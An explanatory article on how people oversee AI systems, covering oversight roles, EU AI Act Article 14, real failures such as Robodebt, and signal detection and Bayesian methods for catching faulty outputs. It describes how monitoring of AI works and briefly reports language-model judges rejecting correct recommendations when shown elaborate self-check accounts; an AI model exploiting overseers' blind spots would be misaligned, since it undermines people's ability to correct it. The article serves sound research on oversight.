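# How people monitor AI systems: detecting faults and building up evidence about a system's behaviour

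## What an overseer of an AI system does

Human oversight of an AI system is deliberate monitoring, by people who can intervene, to reduce the harm that the system's use might cause. These overseers can include a radiologist who checks a diagnostic tool's findings, a welfare officer who reviews automated benefit decisions, or an engineer who follows a model's error rate on a dashboard. To count as overseers, they must have been given the job by an organisation, along with some means of acting on what they see.

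That is a condensed version of the working definition that Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) drew up in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, after a week-long seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. Its most important terms are "deliberate" and "effectiveness". Because oversight must be deliberate, a user who happens to notice a wrong answer is not exercising it, since nobody assigned or trained that person to look. Oversight is effective to the degree that harms become rarer or less severe, so a hospital may have no effective oversight even if a doctor signs every AI-written report.

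An organisation can give its overseers roles of varying difficulty. The least demanding is handover, in which the person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection is harder, since the person has to find inadequate behaviour and decide whether to override it. The hardest is what Gaube and colleagues call synergy, in which the person corrects faulty outputs and leaves sound ones alone, so that person and system together do better than either would separately. An overseer who overturns correct outputs adds new errors to the system's own.

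### An older problem

Research on overseeing AI systems grew out of studies of flight decks and process plants, where automatic controllers took over the routine work and a human operator watched them and stepped in when something went wrong. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explains why that division of labour works less well than it looks.

Bainbridge observed that designers tend to think of the operator as unreliable and try to remove the operator from the system. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection with little support. Skills also fade with disuse, so an operator who once ran the plant by hand but has since only watched it is something of a beginner again. That operator has to take over when the plant is behaving abnormally and the job needs above-average skill. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful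 automated systems, in which people rarely need to intervene, may require the largest investment in training.

A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to judge whether it is doing the job well. In "Ironies of Automation", Bainbridge called this an impossible task. If the computer weighs more variables than a person can, and does so faster, nobody can verify its decisions in real time, and the operator can only judge whether they seem acceptable. The paper argues from industrial experience and earlier studies and has no experiment of its own. "Impossible" is probably too strong when the overseer has independent information to check the system against. A radiologist, for example, can compare the tool's report with the scan.

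### Monitoring and intervening

Monitoring gives an overseer knowledge of what the system is doing, what risks follow from it and how one could respond to them. Intervening requires the power to correct an output, halt a process, pass a case upward, or have the system retrained or redesigned. An overseer can have either the knowledge or the power without the other.

The European Data Protection Supervisor's 2025 briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* describes several real oversight arrangements that failed. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories with different levels of support. Client advisers had the formal authority to override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when an override was appropriate. Some local managers also discouraged or forbade overrides.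 Advisers struggled to tell whether a classification was wrong, and those who could tell often could not change it.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, and in theory had both the understanding and the power to stop a bad one. But management set targets for the number of notices, and many employees processed them without proper review. Gaube and colleagues therefore include willingness, along with authority, skill and a correct picture of the situation, among the things an overseer needs to be able to intervene. The intervention must also be feasible. A stop is ineffective if it takes effect after the harm, or if its consequences are so serious that no one dares use it.

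### From one scan to a whole hospital

Gaube and colleagues join the two activities in a four-step loop: monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene. Their running example is a tool that checks head CT scans for acute haemorrhage (fresh bleeding), marks suspect regions and estimates the probability that the patient is bleeding.

A radiologist can go through all four steps while reading a single scan. The radiologist compares the tool's output with the image and sees that the tool has marked a bleed that is not there or missed a real one. The radiologist then judges that the mistake puts the patient at risk, decides to override the tool, and changes the report.

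The hospital follows the same steps more slowly for the tool as a whole. Dashboards collect errors across many scans, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a gradual change in the tool's performance. The officer works out what a pattern of errors means for care, since false positives lead to unnecessary treatment and false negatives leave patients untreated. A governance committee in the radiology department may then limit the tool to certain groups of patients. The clinical lead may suspend it for the affected conditions, tell the hospital's digital team and report the problem to the vendor.

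The steps form a loop because every intervention changes what the overseers see next. Once the committee has limited the tool to some patients, the error figures cover a different population, and the safety officer has to assess them again. The overseers may also legitimately decide to do nothing. Each step belongs to a role, and one person may hold several roles. For example, the radiologist who uses the tool to make a diagnosis also oversees it when correcting and reporting its errors.

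### Layers of oversight

The loop is fast in *real-time oversight*, where people watch individual outputs and can halt, change or override them before harm occurs. In the slower *systemic oversight*, people examine outputs in aggregate, often over days or weeks, and intervene on a larger scale by retraining the model, redesigning it, or changing how people use it.

The systemic layer exists because people handling individual cases can't see some faults. Suppose the CT tool used to miss four bleeds in a hundred and now misses six. A radiologist who sees a few bleeds a week could hardly notice, but someone reviewing the whole hospital's cases for a year might. Unfairness between groups is also hard to detect from single cases, since a reviewer can seldom tell from one rejected job application whether a hiring tool treats men and women differently.

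*Compliance oversight* enforces legal and contractual duties. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a hospital's compliance officer who acts on patient reports and orders the model to be retrained. They define this layer as real-time monitoring, which fits the example poorly. The authority behind the intervention seems to be what distinguishes this layer.

Overseers in different layers can pass work to each other, as when a radiologist reports a recurring error that only the developers can fix. But having more layers also makes it easier for each overseer to assume that somebody else is watching. Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down who was responsible for what exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the job to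 the other. The four exercises did not measure whether organisations that use the template prevent more harm.

### What monitoring depends on

An overseer relies on cues, which are pieces of information that bear on whether the system is behaving properly. Cues include an output outside the usual range, a broken rule of the domain, a low confidence estimate, a disagreement with a trusted benchmark, and a sign that the system is working under conditions unlike those of its training. Overseers gather this evidence until they have enough to justify intervening. For this reason, Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, the psychologists' term for telling a signal from noise.

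The cue has to be *available*. Suppose the CT tool performs badly on images from a new type of scanner. If the scanner's model number is recorded only in a technical log that radiologists never open, the person best placed to use the cue does not have it. The cue also has to arrive in time, because a warning is of little use to the radiologist after the patient has gone home.

The overseer also has to *notice* the cue. The model number may be on the screen, but in small grey type among twenty other fields, and the overseer may have only a minute for each case. Clear layouts, alerts and training can help.

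Finally, the overseer has to *interpret* the cue correctly. A radiologist, for example, has to decide whether an unfamiliar scanner makes an output doubtful or is irrelevant. That judgment will depend on experience, prior beliefs about the tool, and the perceived downsides of a mistake and of intervening. A clear standard for what counts as a problem makes interpretation easier, and so does feedback about how earlier cases turned out.

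Monitoring fails if any one of these conditions is not met, and each failure needs a different remedy. Training overseers to interpret cues doesn't help when a cue stays in the log and they never see it. Putting every possible cue on the screen makes them all available but may well make each one harder to notice. Saying that the overseer should have been more careful is therefore a poor diagnosis of a missed fault until someone has established what the overseer could see.

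### Approving, watching and auditing

Oversight also differs in when the person acts. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a Dagstuhl seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, records that the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg distinguished several forms of human involvement. A *human in the loop* approves an output before it takes effect. A *human on the loop* watches the system act by itself and can interrupt it. People may also examine outputs afterwards, for instance when someone contests a decision. Monitoring can cover every output or only a sample.

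Prior approval offers the most protection in theory, because the system does nothing without a person's consent. It also takes a lot of the reviewer's attention. AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, says that human intervention in every decision cycle is impossible or undesirable in many cases. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, add that approval easily turns into box-ticking when the process leaves no room for the reviewer's judgement.

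Watching a system with the power to interrupt it saves effort, but it works only if the person understands the outputs and can act before the damage is done. A car's fuel injection, for example, runs too fast for anyone to supervise this way. Auditors don't face that time pressure, and although they work too late to help in the case they are reviewing, they can protect later ones. Manheim and Homewood point out that further review can catch a slip by the first reviewer, but not a type of failure that the reviewers lack the understanding to recognise.

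Manheim and Homewood use "control" to mean constraining or stopping a system before or during its operation, and "oversight" chiefly to mean governance and finding and repairing failures. Gaube and colleagues count the power to intervene as part of oversight, as does European law.

*AI trustworthiness framework* (DIN, 2026), the German standards body's edition of a draft European standard, has separate clauses for retrospective review, intervention when an alert goes off, continuous monitoring, and situations in which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible.

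### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems. Most of the burden falls on companies and public bodies, and only indirectly on the overseers. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider, usually the developer, must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, as Langer and colleagues explain with reference to the Act's Article 26. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be in a position to:

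- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware that people tend to over-rely on a system's output, which the article calls automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decline to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

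For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, at least two competent people must also separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. National or EU lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

The list covers both monitoring and intervention, but every item is something overseers must be able to do. Article 14 does not specify what share of faults they must catch. Manheim and Homewood object that the Act presents oversight as effective without evidence and does not clearly define what it requires, leaving the standards bodies to supply the substance.

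These requirements are not yet binding. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026 known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards were late. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety legislation listed in Annex I. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. DIN took public comments on the draft standard for human oversight until 7 October 2026.

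Systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. In any case, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

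## Telling faulty outputs from sound ones

Article 14 does not specify what share of faults an overseer must catch, and that share alone would be a poor standard. A radiologist who rejected every report from the CT tool would catch all of its mistakes but also discard all of its correct findings. To judge the radiologist, the hospital has to know both the share of bad reports and the share of good reports that the radiologist rejects.

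Researchers use signal detection theory to read those two rates together and separate how well a person tells two things apart from how readily that person says something is there. Statisticians and psychologists developed the theory's modern form in the early 1950s, and an early use was studying how people decide whether they have heard a faint tone.

### Two overlapping curves

In oversight, the signal is a fault in the system's output. It is easy to confuse this with whatever the system itself is looking for. If the CT tool reports no bleeding in a patient who is bleeding, its output is faulty, and a radiologist who notices scores a hit. If the tool correctly marks a bleed and the radiologist overrules it, that is a false alarm, even though there really is a bleed in the scan. Each judgement has one of four outcomes:

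| | Overseer flags the output | Overseer passes the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is faulty** | Hit | Miss |
| **Output is sound** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

Suppose each output gives the overseer an impression of how faulty it looks, on a scale from "looks fine" to "looks terrible". Most sound outputs look fine and most faulty ones look worse, but a few sound outputs look odd and some faulty ones look fine. In the simplest version of the theory, the impressions for each group follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), with the same spread for both. The curve for faulty outputs is centred closer to "looks terrible", and the two curves overlap.

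The overseer chooses a point on the line, called the criterion (c), and flags everything beyond it. Because the curves overlap, no criterion avoids both kinds of error. An overseer who demands more evidence of a fault raises fewer false alarms but misses more faults.

The distance between the two peaks, counted in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, d′. If zero on the line is the point midway between the peaks, the peaks lie at −d′/2 and +d′/2, and the share of each curve beyond the criterion is:

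hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x standard deviations. The function z does the reverse and turns a share back into standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Applying z to both lines and then subtracting one from the other gives the sensitivity, while adding them gives the criterion:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

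c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

An overseer with a d′ of zero cannot tell faulty outputs from sound ones. A positive c means the overseer is reluctant to flag outputs, and a negative c means they are eager to.

In an experiment in *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in some of the verdicts of an AI system that rates teaching videos, and experts checked the verdicts. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and flagged 10% of the correct verdicts. Since z(0.44) is −0.15 and z(0.10) is −1.28, d′ is about 1.1 and c is about 0.7. The experts could tell good verdicts from bad ones moderately well but were reluctant to flag verdicts as wrong. They were even more reluctant to revise their own ratings, which they did in 21% of the cases with a planted error and 17% of the cases without one.

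### Why one rate is not enough

If an overseer becomes more lenient or more strict while d′ stays the same, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate rise or fall together. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible criterion gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. For a d′ of 1.5, the curve passes through a hit rate of 38% at a false-alarm rate of 3.5%, and through 77% at 23%. For an overseer with no sensitivity, the curve is a straight diagonal on which the two rates are equal. The more sensitive the overseer, the further the curve bows above that diagonal.

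The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty output looks worse to the overseer than a randomly chosen sound one. It is 0.5 for guessing and about 0.86 for a d′ of 1.5. Researchers often prefer the area to d′ when the two bell curves seem to have different spreads. Different spreads are probably common in oversight, because some faults are obvious and others are almost invisible.

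A fall in the hit rate could mean that an overseer has become less sensitive to faults or merely stricter about what to flag. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain how the false-alarm rate distinguishes the two. False alarms rise if sensitivity has dropped and fall if the overseer has become stricter. But if the overseer was already raising almost no false alarms, that rate can barely fall, and the two explanations look the same in the data.

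Overseers can also reject sound outputs. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five language models, rather than people, judged 19 restaurant recommendations, each in a correct version and in a version that broke one of the customer's requirements. The researchers varied how detailed an account of the recommender's own checks came with each recommendation. Across all five models, the hit rate (the share of faulty recommendations caught) rose from 99.3% with no account to 100% with the most elaborate one. In the most susceptible model, however, the share of correct recommendations rejected rose from 58% to 96%, an increase that the hit rate alone would not show.

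Chen and colleagues interpret this as a shift of criterion towards rejection. That is plausible, but a hit rate near 100% can hardly rise, so the result does not rule out some loss of sensitivity as well.

Sensitivity, or d′, is also hard to estimate from small tests. If a reviewer catches all five planted faults, the hit rate is 100% and z is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, recommends adding half a case to the number of hits and one to the number of faults, then adding half a case to the number of false alarms and one to the number of sound outputs. A reviewer who catches all five faults and flags none of 20 sound outputs then gets a hit rate of 5.5/6, a false-alarm rate of 0.5/21, and a d′ of about 3.4. A perfect score on 50 faults and 200 sound outputs would give 5.1. The correction strongly affects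 the result when there are so few cases, which is why the paper advises estimating sensitivity across several test items.

### Where to draw the line

The best criterion depends on how common faults are and how bad each kind of mistake is. The base rate, p, is the share of outputs that are faulty. The likelihood ratio for an output that gives the impression x is the height of the faulty curve at x divided by the height of the sound curve at x. If both curves are normal with equal spread, the squared terms cancel and the ratio is e^(d′x).

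Before looking, the odds that an output is faulty are p/(1 − p). After looking, they are those odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Flagging is worthwhile when the expected cost of passing the output exceeds the expected cost of flagging it:

p × e^(d′x) × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

The best criterion is the value of x at which the two sides are equal. Rearranging gives a threshold for the likelihood ratio, usually written β, and from it the criterion:

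β = [(1 − p)/p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

c = ln β / d′

If correct decisions also bring benefits, the value of a correct rejection is added to the cost of a false alarm, and the value of a hit is added to the cost of a miss. Because the criterion c depends on the logarithm of β, the effects of base rate and costs on c are additive, as *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* points out. Rare faults raise the criterion and costly misses lower it, so the two effects can cancel exactly.

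If 2% of a system's outputs are faulty, then out of 10,000 outputs, 200 are faulty and 9,800 are sound, so the odds against a fault are 49 to 1. For an overseer with a d′ of 1.5, if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, β is 49 and the best criterion is ln 49 / 1.5, or about 2.6. With that criterion, the overseer catches about 7 of the 200 faults, or 3%, and raises 4 false alarms. The total is about 198 mistakes, compared with 200 if nobody had checked the outputs.

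Now suppose that a miss costs 49 times as much as a false alarm. The cost ratio cancels the odds, β is 1, and the best criterion is 0. The overseer catches 155 faults, or 77%, but also flags 23% of the sound outputs, which is about 2,220 of them. The precision of flags, meaning the share of flagged outputs that are really faulty, is only about 6.5%:

precision = (p × hit rate) / [p × hit rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate]

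Someone has to check about fifteen flags to find each real fault. Given the losses assigned to false alarms and missed faults, this policy is still better than passing everything. If a false alarm counts as one unit of loss, the policy's total loss is about 4,400 units, compared with 9,800 for passing everything.

| d′ | Cost of a miss (false alarm = 1) | Best c | Faults caught | Sound outputs flagged | Precision of flags |
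|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 2.6 | 3% | 0.04% | 62% |
| 1.5 | 10 | 1.1 | 38% | 3.5% | 18% |
| 1.5 | 49 | 0 | 77% | 23% | 6.5% |
| 3.0 | 1 | 1.3 | 58% | 0.3% | 82% |
| 3.0 | 49 | 0 | 93% | 6.7% | 22% |

In the first three rows, the overseer's ability stays the same, and catching more faults always means more false alarms. A more sensitive overseer can catch more faults with fewer false alarms. The settings shown are also the best possible ones, and real overseers may not find them, particularly when faults are rare.

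Precision, the share of an overseer's flags that are correct, depends partly on how common faults are. Low precision therefore doesn't by itself show that an overseer is bad at the job, and high precision in a test is a poor guide to precision at work. In the *EduPanel* experiment, about a quarter of the expert ratings concerned planted errors. With a hit rate of 44% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, about 59% of flags would be correct in such a mix. If only 2% of the outputs were faulty and the experts behaved the same way, 8% of flags would be correct.

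The criterion can also determine whether an overseer helps at all. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article for general readers, describes a hypothetical diagnostic tool called DocBot that is right in 90% of cases and is overseen by doctors who are right in 80%. It raises the question of how often the doctors could tell the tool's right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose there are only two possible diagnoses and the doctors' errors are unrelated to DocBot's. A doctor who overrules DocBot at every disagreement catches 80% of its errors and overturns 20% of its correct answers, which gives a d′ of about 1.7 and a c of 0. Among 100 patients, this doctor corrects 8 wrong diagnoses but overturns 18 correct ones, so accuracy falls from 90% to 80%.

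The best criterion for that doctor is about 1.3, assuming that the doctor's impressions come in degrees and follow the two bell curves. At this criterion, the doctor overrules DocBot only when fairly sure. The doctor then corrects about 3 wrong diagnoses and changes between 1 and 2 right ones to wrong, which raises accuracy to almost 92%. The gain is small, but it requires no extra medical knowledge and is an instance of what Gaube and colleagues call synergy.

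### Inaccurate and unfair outputs

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2025) make the case for using this theory to study the oversight of AI. They argue that oversight can't reliably reduce risk unless people reliably detect errors. They count both inaccurate and unfair outputs as errors. Sensitivity is how well people detect these errors, and response bias, which c measures, is their tendency to report an error given the evidence they perceive.

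Counting hits and false alarms is straightforward for inaccuracy, because a later scan or an operation may show whether the patient was bleeding. For unfairness, someone has to choose a standard of fairness before a researcher can sort outputs into fair and unfair ones and count hits and false alarms.

In *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026) asked participants to review a company's decisions about pay raises and flag any that might be biased. Participants first learned a merit rule based on three performance scores. They then saw each employee's name, portrait and scores, along with the decision of a panel of supervisors. A decision counted as a signal if it broke the rule, either by denying a deserved raise or by granting an undeserved one.

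The participants were more likely to suspect discrimination when a decision was harmful, such as a denied raise. Harm had a large effect on their criterion (how readily they suspected discrimination) but only a small effect on their sensitivity (how well they distinguished discriminatory decisions from fair ones). They were also more likely to flag decisions that fitted a familiar pattern, such as a woman being denied a raise, and this was also an effect on their criterion.

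The last of the five studies traced the two effects to different steps in the judgement. Harm influenced what people considered a fair standard, even though the experimenters had taught them one. The familiar pattern influenced whether they attributed an unfair outcome to discrimination. Human supervisors made the decisions in these studies, so it is unclear how far the results apply to a hiring algorithm. People might, for instance, be slower to suspect a machine of sexism.

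### What moves sensitivity and what moves the criterion

Langer, Baum and Schlicker group the influences on error detection into task, system and person factors. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar division into technical design, individual factors and working conditions. These groupings help an organisation identify who could make a change, but they are not enough by themselves to predict its effect, because each group includes some factors that alter sensitivity and others that alter the criterion.

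Among the features of the task, the base rate of faults and the consequences of mistakes affect the criterion. Neither makes a faulty report look any different from a sound one. The strength of the evidence of a fault, and the time and attention the overseer can give it, mainly affect sensitivity. A manager who wants reviewers to catch more faults can therefore give them more time per case, or tell them they will lose their jobs if they miss one. The threat will probably produce more hits, but it will also produce more false alarms.

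The system's design can affect either. A second source of information, such as an earlier scan of the same patient, should raise sensitivity. A recommendation from the AI may have a different effect, as Benk and Miller (2026) found in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*. Their 290 participants did word puzzles in which they saw 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. Some worked alone, and others had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time.

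Unaided participants were cautious, with a criterion (c) of roughly 1.2. Those who received the AI's recommendations had a criterion 0.19 to 0.34 lower, depending on what came with the recommendation. Neither sensitivity nor overall accuracy differed reliably between the groups, so comparing accuracy alone would have shown no effect of the AI. A tool that let people explore the evidence without recommending an answer left the criterion about the same. In this experiment, though, a "hit" meant finding a theme in the words rather than a fault in the AI's answer. The results therefore show that recommendations can shift people's standards of evidence, but not that they make people worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

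Benk and Miller found that people who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but no different criterion. They conclude that expertise does not protect against the shift in criterion that recommendations cause. Their participants were members of the public with varying knowledge of word puzzles, so the study is weak evidence about professionals such as radiologists. The result does fit the theory, which treats knowing more about the task and knowing how often to object as separate skills. Training overseers to recognise faults may not change their criterion, and they would also need to learn the base rate of faults and the consequences of each kind of error.

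Langer, Baum and Schlicker's scheme is a set of questions for experiments to answer, and it is sometimes hard to tell whether an influence affects sensitivity or the criterion. For example, an explanation from the AI could raise sensitivity by exposing a flaw in the output, or it could make every output look better, including faulty ones. In the theory, a uniform change in how suspicious all outputs look counts as a shift of criterion, whether or not the overseer has consciously changed standards.

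### What counts as noise

Researchers who use the theory call the sound outputs "noise" because the signal has to stand out from them. They also use "noise" for the scatter that makes the two curves wide. The scatter matters more to an overseer, since d′ is the gap between the peaks divided by the scatter. If the scatter grows by half while the gap stays the same, a d′ of 1.5 falls to 1.0.

Some of the variation in people's judgements comes from the cases themselves. A faint shadow on a CT scan may be a small bleed or an artefact of the machine, so when an AI tool calls it a bleed, the radiologist has no clear grounds to agree or disagree. Examining the same scan more carefully doesn't help much, though a different kind of scan might.

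Variation in the system's outputs also adds scatter to the overseer's impressions. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, sometimes changing only the wording. A fluent answer may be wrong even when a clumsy, hedged one is correct. If the overseer uses polish as a cue, these differences make the impressions vary more without helping to show which answers are right.

For *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three experts with doctoral-level training rated the results of 280 AI-run social science projects, using the same written rubric and without knowing which version of the system had produced them. Their average agreement was 0.67 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is respectable for work of this kind, but an output's rating still depended partly on who reviewed it.

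Reviewers may disagree because one is stricter than another, a difference in criterion that an organisation could correct with shared examples. They may also disagree because each reviewer's impressions fluctuate from case to case. A criterion that shifts from hour to hour has the same effect as fluctuating impressions, making a reviewer look less sensitive than a steady one who is equally good at spotting faults.

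Averaging the impressions of several reviewers reduces only the variation that comes from the reviewers. Suppose that half of the variance behind a d′ of 1.5 comes from reviewers, who vary independently of each other, and half from the cases and outputs. Averaging two reviewers' impressions raises d′ to about 1.7. Adding more reviewers cannot raise it above about 2.1, because the variation from the cases and outputs affects all of them in the same way.

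### Where the theory strains

All of these calculations assume that somebody knows which outputs are faulty. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, note that fairness has several definitions that cannot all be satisfied at once. For example, suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified. A hiring tool that picks exactly the qualified applicants is fair if fairness means choosing on merit, but unfair if it means choosing equal shares of men and women. A tool that picks 50 of each must turn down at least ten qualified men and accept at least ten unqualified women.

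An overseer's hits under one of these standards may be false alarms under the other. Someone who consistently applies a standard other than the one used to score them will appear to have poor sensitivity, when the real problem is a disagreement about what the job is. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, ask who decides which standard applies. The provider of a hiring system might specify minimum selection rates for minority groups as its test of fairness, but it is unclear whether that would bind the overseer at the company that uses the system. If it would not, the standard can change as the system passes from one organisation to the next.

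One practical solution is to use the written rules as the standard. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* counts it as a false alarm when a person blocks something that breaks no written rule, and says the right response is to take the matter to whoever has the authority to decide it. This standard makes it possible to test overseers, but it gives no credit for a hit to an overseer who correctly sees that the rule itself is unjust. An organisation that adopts it therefore needs another channel for such objections.

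Faults also differ in how much harm they do, but d′ weights them all equally. Two radiologists may each catch 80 of the CT tool's 100 errors, but one misses 20 trivial measurement errors while the other misses 20 bleeds. Gaube and colleagues measure effectiveness by the severity of harm as well as its likelihood, and by that measure the second radiologist is much less effective.

The decision rule can account for differences in severity if the overseer can estimate what kind of fault an output might contain. The overseer multiplies the probability of each kind of fault by the harm it would do if missed, adds these up, and compares the sum with the expected harm of a false alarm. If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm, the overseer should flag an output with a 1% chance of a fault that does 200 units, but not one with a 30% chance of a fault that does 1 unit. A single threshold for the probability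 of a fault cannot get both cases right, because the trivial fault is much more likely. Measuring an overseer's performance then requires a separate hit rate for each serious kind of fault, and serious faults are often too rare to estimate one.

The basic theory also treats each judgement as a single look at a single output. A radiologist who is unsure can look again, but the theory doesn't account for how long that takes or when to stop. It also doesn't cover faults that show up only across many outputs. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 physicians and final-year medical students classify heart sounds with the help of an AI that got steadily worse. Its accuracy was 90% in the first block of ten recordings, then 60%, then 50%, and 0% in the last block.

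The participants caught some of the individual errors. Even in the last block they classified 58% of the recordings correctly, which they could do only by disagreeing with the AI. But after the experiment, only 12.5% of them reported without being asked that the AI had become less reliable, and only 37.5% did so when the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed.

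## How evidence adds up within one judgement

A radiologist who doubts one of the CT tool's reports can enlarge the image, pull up an earlier scan or ask a colleague before deciding. Each step takes time and adds a little evidence. A theory of such judgements needs a rule for combining the evidence and a rule for when to stop collecting it.

### Updating the odds

The odds calculation for a single look extends easily to several. The overseer starts with the prior odds that the output is faulty and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence:

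posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × LR₃ …

This is Bayes' rule in its odds form. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

ln(posterior odds) = ln(prior odds) + ln LR₁ + ln LR₂ + ln LR₃ …

Evidence adds a positive number to the sum if it is more common with faulty outputs than with sound ones, and a negative number if it is less common. Evidence that is equally common with both adds nothing, even if it looks reassuring.

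Suppose 10% of the programs an AI system writes contain a defect, and a reviewer runs a test that every sound program passes, but so do 95% of defective ones. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95, which lowers the odds of a defect from 0.111 to 0.106 and the probability from 10% to 9.5%. If only 20% of defective programs passed the test, a pass would lower the odds to 0.022 and the probability to 2.2%.

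The reviewer sees a pass in both cases, but it would take more than thirty passes on independent 95% tests to provide as much reassurance as one pass on the 20% test. To judge how much reassurance a pass provides, the reviewer has to know, or at least guess, how often faulty work would get through. Checking that a program starts without crashing is probably a weak test for most defects, while comparing its output with figures worked out by hand is probably a stronger one.

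### Why repeating a check adds little

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent among faulty outputs and also among sound ones. Within each group, the result of one check must not change the chances of each result on the next.

Running the same test twice breaks this condition. If the test always gives the same result for the same program, any program that passed once will pass again, whether or not it is defective. The likelihood ratio of the second pass is therefore 1, and the probability of a defect stays at 2.2%. Passing a different test that also lets through 20% of defective programs, independently of the first, would lower it to 0.4%.

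Most second checks fall in between. If 90% of the defective programs that pass one test also pass the next, passing the second test lowers the probability of a defect only from 2.2% to 2.0%. Rereading a report with the same idea of what might be wrong probably adds about as little. It helps mainly when the reviewer was distracted the first time.

Agreement between a person and an AI system is also weaker evidence when their judgements are not independent. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a paper on combining human and AI judgements, assumes independence for simplicity. Under that assumption, if a reviewer is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question and the system is right 90% of the time, both are right in 72% of cases and both are wrong in 2%, so when they agree, they are right about 97% of the time. But if the reviewer copies the system's answer, they always agree, and the answer is right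 only 90% of the time.

### When to stop looking

The statisticians Wald and Barnard independently worked out a stopping rule during the Second World War. In *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945), Wald describes accumulating cases until the total evidence is strong enough to choose. The investigator decides beforehand how much risk of each kind of wrong decision is acceptable, and those two risks determine how strong the evidence must be.

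For an overseer, the risks are the tolerated miss rate and the tolerated false-alarm rate. The overseer adds up the log likelihood ratios, starting from zero, and continues until the sum crosses one of these limits:

flag the output if the sum reaches ln[(1 − miss rate) / false-alarm rate]

pass the output if the sum falls to ln[miss rate / (1 − false-alarm rate)]

The upper limit depends on how often each kind of output should be flagged. A faulty output should be flagged with probability 1 − miss rate and a sound one with probability equal to the false-alarm rate, so the evidence for a flag should favour a fault by the ratio of the first probability to the second. The lower limit follows in the same way from the probabilities of a pass. Both limits are approximate because the last piece of evidence usually takes the sum slightly past the limit.

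Suppose a reviewer checks the citations in an AI-written report one by one and will accept 1% misses and 5% false alarms. The limits are then about 3.0 and −4.6. If 30% of the citations in a faulty report fail to support the text, compared with 5% in a sound report, each bad citation adds ln(0.30/0.05), or 1.8, and each good one adds ln(0.70/0.95), or −0.3.

Two bad citations at the start are enough to flag the report, but passing it takes 15 good ones in a row. If the first citation is bad, the reviewer needs 21 good ones after it to pass the report. Passing takes longer partly because the reviewer tolerates few misses. It is also because a good citation is weak evidence, since most citations in a faulty report are good too. The calculation assumes that bad citations occur independently. If several of them come from the same misread article, they should count for less.

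These limits do not depend on the base rate of faults, because the reviewer set the tolerated error rates separately for faulty and sound reports. A reviewer who instead wants a given level of confidence about each report should start the sum at the log of the prior odds. When faults are rare, the sum then starts closer to the limit for passing a report.

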